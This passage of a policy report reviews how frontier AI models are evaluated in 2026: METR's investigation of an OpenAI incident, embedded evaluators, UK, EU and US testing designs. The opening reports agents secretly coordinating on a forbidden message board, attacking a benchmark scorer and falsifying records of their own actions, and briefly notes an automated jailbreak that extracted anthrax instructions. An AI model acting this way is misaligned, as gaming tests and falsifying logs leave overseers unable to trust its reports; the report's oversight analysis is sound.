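OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents had written for themselves, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine researchers in some depth. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records and valued that use at about $400,000.

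They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to focus more on learning how to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer than on stealing the answers. Some had also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found successful small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. This matters for every kind of tester, because most judge what a model did by reading such records.

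METR's first visit to OpenAI was supposed to be the only one. METR had received about 285 records that OpenAI's staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, and they revised their report substantially. OpenAI could have refused, and METR would then have had to publish weaker findings or none.

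METR could not run the prototype that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked all access to it. METR could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them itself. There were too many records to read, so the investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. A month earlier, according to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data, but it got only part of this.

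The questions OpenAI and METR agreed on were narrower still. They mainly covered how the agents had behaved and why, and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The public therefore learned about the missed warnings from OpenAI, and the outside investigators had no mandate to judge them. Those warnings are central to whether the company should be trusted to run such tests.

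OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited METR to thirty quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and said that none were important to its conclusions apart from those it described in the text. It also admitted that it had made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. METR stood by its findings, but a body that could investigate without an invitation would not have had to make that compromise.

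### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers take in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to the idea immediately, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so too.

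Anthropic began by naming Accenture, the consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the work would be led by Faculty, an Accenture-owned AI company that had worked with the British institute in its early days. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does have such business, and could lose it along with the evaluation contract if it offended Anthropic.

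METR has much stronger terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can ask it to remove some kinds of information, such as customers' data, privileged legal material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

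METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological dangers, is at that level. So the organisation that knows most about one of the main weapons risks has the weakest right to publish its findings. Some restriction makes sense because its results could contain dangerous information, but Anthropic could let it publish a general verdict without the details.

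An early report under METR's name showed how much a company can still withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one reported in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and listed what it could and could not discuss, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. METR also acknowledged that much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations.

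OpenAI took longer. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful results. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitoring.
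- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo might still be unable to publish an employee's account of a problem that left no trace in the records.

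Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise because the evaluators can access only some internal resources. This criticism is persuasive. OpenAI grants each evaluator what it needs for an agreed assessment, so an evaluator who finds an unexpected problem may have to ask permission to follow it up. Mowshowitz also noted reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

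Most of this work examines whether models behave as their developers intend. Apart from SecureBio's reviews, it has little to do with whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Embedded evaluators could still improve weapons tests by checking that a developer supplied the right version of a model, tested it hard enough and reported every result, none of which an outside virologist can check remotely.

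### The White House Accord and its limits

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that extended the idea of outside scrutiny to more companies. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As Anthropic describes it, the companies promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". That promise is weaker than the pledges of 12 September. A company could plausibly keep it by having a firm visit once a year to check that the company had followed its own procedures.

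OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord but worried that OpenAI was retreating to the easier of its two promises.

The companies also have considerable control over what outside evaluators see, which risks they study and what reaches the public, as Tom's Guide points out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, went further and argued that METR could not be a meaningful check at all, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR had itself disclosed those ties, and that it shares a research centre with some AI developers' staff. Gyges thought that an accountant with similar connections would have to withdraw from an audit.

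Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which give METR the right to publish and so answer part of Gyges's objection. METR has also shown that it will tell readers when a company removes important evidence. Money has become less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and does not depend on fees from OpenAI. But the accord does not let METR stay if a company asks it to leave. Audits required by law would not depend on a company's goodwill in this way.

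METR may also be taking on too much. By November it was working inside Anthropic, investigating that company's four incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks, and preparing assessments at OpenAI. UK AISI had also asked it to review the 19 unsanctioned actions. Several developers had relied on Irregular, and now the industry relies on METR to explain what went wrong. This makes METR a tempting target for attackers. Earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An attacker who got into a developer's systems through an embedded evaluator might find much more.

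It is unclear whether any of these evaluators can hold classified information. Employee-level access does not include it, because most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. Accenture is the most likely exception, since its American federal business does classified work for the government, but the Anthropic evaluation is a separate job led by Faculty. Without clearances, embedded evaluators can check whether Anthropic or OpenAI ran its unclassified biological tests properly, but they cannot repeat NNSA's nuclear tests or see the threshold the NSA uses to decide that a model's cyber abilities are dangerous.

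## Late 2026: institutional designs in use and on offer

Most evaluators at AI companies cannot see classified tests, and the NSA has no special knowledge of biology or chemistry. Other designs could compete with the NSA's process under Executive Order 14409 or fill its gaps. Britain and the European Union already use two of them, some US states have chosen audits, and the rest are proposals or occasional exercises.

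### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the UK AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025, is the best-funded public tester. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

UK AISI sets, runs and judges its own tests, with help from contractors and other parts of government. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 *New York Times* feature carried by the *Indian Express*, describes a staff of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. In one test, four of them used a program that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for producing anthrax.

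The institute can turn to the intelligence agencies for secret knowledge. Its former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Security Matters lists the institute, GCHQ and the Defence Ministry's science laboratory among the partners in a research programme on AI security. A civilian body can therefore use security-cleared specialists and still make the final judgement itself, which is the main difference from the NSA's process.

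UK AISI also publishes more than the Americans do. It released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and CEPA, a Washington research institute, points out that UK AISI shares methods through Inspect, its open-source testing software. UK AISI publishes much less about biological and chemical weapons. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but it means that UK AISI has been open mainly about cyberattacks.

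In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This brought it closer to political power, much as CAISSI's new reporting line did, but the government announced the move and a named department is responsible for the institute. Parliament has still had trouble questioning it. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that a House of Commons committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited until September for a reply proposing a date when members would be away.

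### What happens when the developers are abroad

The institute's greatest weakness is that it cannot require developers to submit models for testing. In October 2025, when a member of Parliament asked about compulsory testing, the minister replied that the institute tested in "voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

That arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. The US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* adds that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not supply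 UK AISI with Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to American organisations.

A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it had not previously prevented the British institute from getting early access. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute had access to Mythos and Fable before their release (the debate is in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), and the institute had also tested GPT-6 Astra early. The US agencies may have finished sooner in those cases.

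By 12 October the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was confident about access, but added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute's results on GPT-6.2 Astra that December suggest the interruption was short.

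A British law would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could not overrule American export controls, and a developer could keep its model out of Britain. The government proposed no such law in October. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the government's plans.

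The government is also relying on OpenAI and Anthropic to provide up to £200 million in model credits for its planned £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting biological threats. The lab will not test those companies' models for UK AISI, but ministers who depend on the credits have another reason to avoid a quarrel with them.

### The European Union

The EU has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act does not require testers from outside the company.

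The EU's code of practice of July 2025 goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a recognised way to show that they are obeying the Act. Signatories must assess four dangers, including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless their model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the added uncertainty.

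The second exception could matter most for CBRN weapons. Evaluators must have experience with the specific danger and be able to keep information secure, and few organisations meet both conditions in this field. A developer could search in good faith, find no qualified evaluator available, and release the model after testing it only in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused and has to show compliance in some other way.

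Under the code, the developer sets most of the tests, runs them with its chosen evaluators and normally pays for them. It then sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The office does not approve models in advance, so the developer decides whether to release them. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover if the developer refuses. The public may get only a summary of the developer's report.

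The AI Office can also test a model itself if the developer's documents are inadequate or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can require access to the model and appoint outside experts, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to dangers. The Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance, with separate contracts for CBRN and cyberattack risks. The sum is small compared with UK AISI's annual budget, though it doesn't cover the office's own staff.

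More funding would give the EU little access to secret knowledge. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and allow a government to withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, and nothing obliges it to lend the EU its weapon designers. Even Commission officials' security clearances depend on investigations by their home countries. The AI Office can therefore build expertise in virology and ordinary hacking, but for nuclear weapons it has to rely on a willing member state or on what the developer reports.

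### Audits required by US states

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. California's milder 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much outsiders take part.

An auditor normally checks whether a developer did what it had promised, rather than testing the model for dangerous capabilities. The developer sets and runs the tests, decides on release, and usually pays the auditor. Like an embedded evaluator, an auditor could check much of a developer's CBRN testing without being a weapons expert. For example, it could check whether the developer chose the pass mark before testing began.

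The auditor could not easily tell whether the developer had tested the right skill, so a developer could pass its audit every year with a well-run test of the wrong one. OpenAI's nuclear test of o1, for example, consisted of 87 multiple-choice questions. An ordinary auditor could confirm that OpenAI had asked all 87 and added up the scores correctly, but not whether a model that scored well could help someone get closer to building a nuclear weapon.

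Auditors can hire virologists and network-security experts to help with this judgement, but they cannot do the same for nuclear weapons, because a state legislature cannot clear anyone to see Restricted Data. It would be sensible to require auditors to name the specialists they used and state which dangers they could not judge. Otherwise, customers might take a clean audit to mean that a model is safe in every respect.

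### A cleared assessor between the developer and the NSA

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan Liu that would keep the NSA in charge but take the testing away from it. The NSA's director helps write the classified standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake that could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Liu also thinks developers may stop volunteering if they cannot tell whether the government treats them equally.

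The plan gives the testing to federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Liu suggests four with experience in cybersecurity and AI, among them MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The federation also includes the plan in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). It has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmark.
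2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to an FFRDC.
3. The FFRDC tests the model on secure, isolated computers and keeps complete records.
4. It sends the government a classified report. For each standard, the verdict is that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision.

The director could still reject the laboratory's verdict, but that verdict would already be on record in writing. Liu borrows this division of roles from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service and an agency official accepts or rejects the risk. Liu's version would be more independent of industry in one way, because the Defense Department would pay the FFRDCs, whereas cloud companies pay their own assessors. The laboratories already have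 cleared staff and secure buildings, and their agreements limit the work they can do for anyone else.

They are much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, sponsors all four. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA itself, so it would be a poor choice to check its sponsor. Liu concedes that FFRDCs are not perfectly insulated, and mentions that Congress's audit office has criticized weak oversight, uncompetitive contracts and laboratories that drift beyond their purpose.

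The plan also separates the two roles less completely than its main argument suggests. An FFRDC would check whether a model passes the NSA's threshold, but the plan assigns no one to check whether that threshold is set correctly. Congress's security-cleared auditors could do that, as could a second laboratory that did not run the tests.

Liu estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. That is roughly $2–2.5 million per evaluation in the first year, if the low cost goes with the low number and the high cost with the high one. The Defense Department would need 38 to 58 staff-years of work, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress allows it to buy from such laboratories. The figures are rough, and Liu wants the department and the laboratories to make a proper estimate.

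Time may be the harder constraint. Liu accepts that another organisation would require more coordination but does not estimate the delay. The evaluations would take 20 to 30 of the staff-years, or about one staff-year per model. To fit one staff-year into the 30 days the executive order allows, about 12 people would have to test the model full-time. If assigning the work and moving the model to a secure computer took ten of those days, the laboratory would need 18 people to do the same testing in the remaining 20. The Defense Department could save time by agreeing the contract in advance and having a team ready before a model arrives.

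Liu rejects CAISI as the assessor because it has too little money and is not a national-security body. Its budget could change, and its role is partly a matter of choice, since it already takes part in classified testing with other agencies. Under the plan, NIST, CAISI's parent, would have the smaller job of publishing criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. The test results would not be public.

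The plan and the order it would amend cover only cyber dangers. The same design could work for other weapons because the government already has suitable laboratories. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are FFRDCs sponsored by the Energy Department, and the federal biodefence laboratory NBACC has also operated as one. The laboratories would need sponsors other than the NSA and standards written by experts on those weapons.

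### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and give the department any information it requested. A company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would set, run and judge the tests, some of which would be classified. As introduced, the bill did not require a model to do well in the tests before release.

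The Energy Department is the obvious agency to test AI models for nuclear dangers. Its laboratories also have biologists, chemists, buildings cleared for classified work and some of the world's fastest computers. But it has less experience than the NSA in attacking computer networks, and it also has a conflict of interest because it wants AI companies as partners in its own scientific work. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

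Other bills would give the department a supporting role. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties reintroduced in February 2026, would create testbeds that use the national laboratories to study what AI systems can do (FedScoop, *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*). It would also have NIST develop the ability to red-team models (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). The bill's standards would be voluntary.

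In June, members of the House from both parties published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Passing the bill would not itself provide the money, which Congress would have to approve separately, but a legal mandate would make it harder for officials to silence or rename the centre.

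Senate negotiators discussed stronger powers in September. Under their proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test models. The government could also try to block a release it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Of the congressional proposals described here, only this one centred on a power to stop a release, though the negotiators had not settled how it would work. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, said the measure was unlikely to pass because Trump had suggested that existing law was adequate.

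A court would also need evidence. If the case against a model rested on classified tests, the judge could examine the evidence in private, but the developer might not see enough of it to respond. Independent assessors with security clearances would help, since the judge would not have to rely on the agency's account alone.

Both the House draft and the Senate proposal would stop states from enforcing some of their own rules on advanced models, so Illinois's audits could be blocked before they start. Congress would be making a bad exchange if it replaced a compulsory audit with a voluntary test. A federal tester with the power to demand models would be a better replacement.

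### Contractors that build tests for governments

In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), Scale AI proposes that private firms do most of the technical work. The government would choose which dangers to test for, supply subject specialists and interpret the results. Contractors would build and run the tests, and developers would provide early access to their models under formal agreements. Scale says the arrangement needs no new law or agency. The company already works this way with CAISSI, and the two built the DualChem chemistry benchmark together. It reports similar arrangements with Britain and South Korea.

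The division makes sense for unclassified work. A contractor can hire engineers quickly and reuse its software, while the government concentrates on what only it knows. The government would presumably pay for the tests, since it would commission them. It would also decide what to publish, and developers would still decide whether to release their models. Scale does not explain who would hold clearances, but contractors in other fields routinely obtain them for their staff and premises.

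Scale would profit from this proposal, and it does not adequately support its claim that risks can be "impartially evaluated". The company has worked for leading developers since 2023, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. If a government hired Scale to test a model from Meta or one of Meta's rivals, the firm would have a stake in the result. The government could exclude Scale from such tests, but they include many of the most important ones.

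One contractor's mistake can also affect several clients, as happened with Irregular's test environments. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping enough skilled staff to rebuild a sample of the tests and by hiring at least two firms for each subject. Both precautions cost money, and a government that hires contractors because it has few experts may struggle to check their work.

### Joint testing and secrets between allies

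National institutes can also test a model together. Britain agreed on testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore when it founded its institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Australia, Canada, France, India and Japan have since formed similar bodies. Joint work saves small institutes from building every test themselves and lets a developer answer one set of questions instead of eight.

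The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was an easy case because both governments could examine the model without first settling who was allowed to share an American company's product. The dispute of September 2026 shows that even close allies can lose access to unreleased American models before any state secret is involved.

Secret test questions are harder to share because a government that receives another's intelligence normally needs permission to pass it on. A group of eight can therefore use only what all eight are allowed to see. Nuclear information has tighter rules. Under a 1958 defence agreement, the United States and Britain can exchange nuclear-weapon secrets, including Restricted Data, so their weapons laboratories could in principle test a model together. The United States has no equally broad arrangement with any other country that has an AI institute.

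Institutes can avoid some of this by agreeing on the method and the pass mark, running the secret questions separately and exchanging only their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, the developer has two fairly independent opinions. If they differ, the testers may be unable to explain why, because explaining would reveal the questions. The developer would then have to choose between a warning and a reassurance without being able to examine either.

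The table compares the designs. In the row on Congress, it shows the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as introduced.

| Design | Sets the test | Runs it | Judges it | Decides on release | Pays | Holds clearances | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA process | NSA, Treasury, CISA | US agencies | NSA director | Developer | US government | Agency staff | Almost nothing |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI | Developer | UK government | Partner agencies, some staff | Many cyber results, little on weapons |
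| EU code | Developer | Developer and outside evaluators | Developer, then AI Office | Developer, but the EU can seek withdrawal | Mainly developer | People cleared by member states | Summaries at most |
| State audits | Developer | Developer | Auditor, on compliance | Developer | Usually developer | Nobody, as a rule | Depends on the state |
| FFRDC plan | NSA and other agencies | FFRDC | NSA director, using the FFRDC's report | Developer | Defense Department | FFRDC and agency staff | Criteria for early access |
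| Energy Department bill | Energy Department | Energy Department | Energy Department | Developer, if it takes part | US government | Department and laboratory staff | Largely up to the department |
| Scale's proposal | Government and contractor | Contractor | Government | Developer | Government, presumably | Not specified | Up to the government |
| Joint testing | Institutes together | Each institute | Institutes together | Developer | Each government | Each country's own specialists | Some joint reports |
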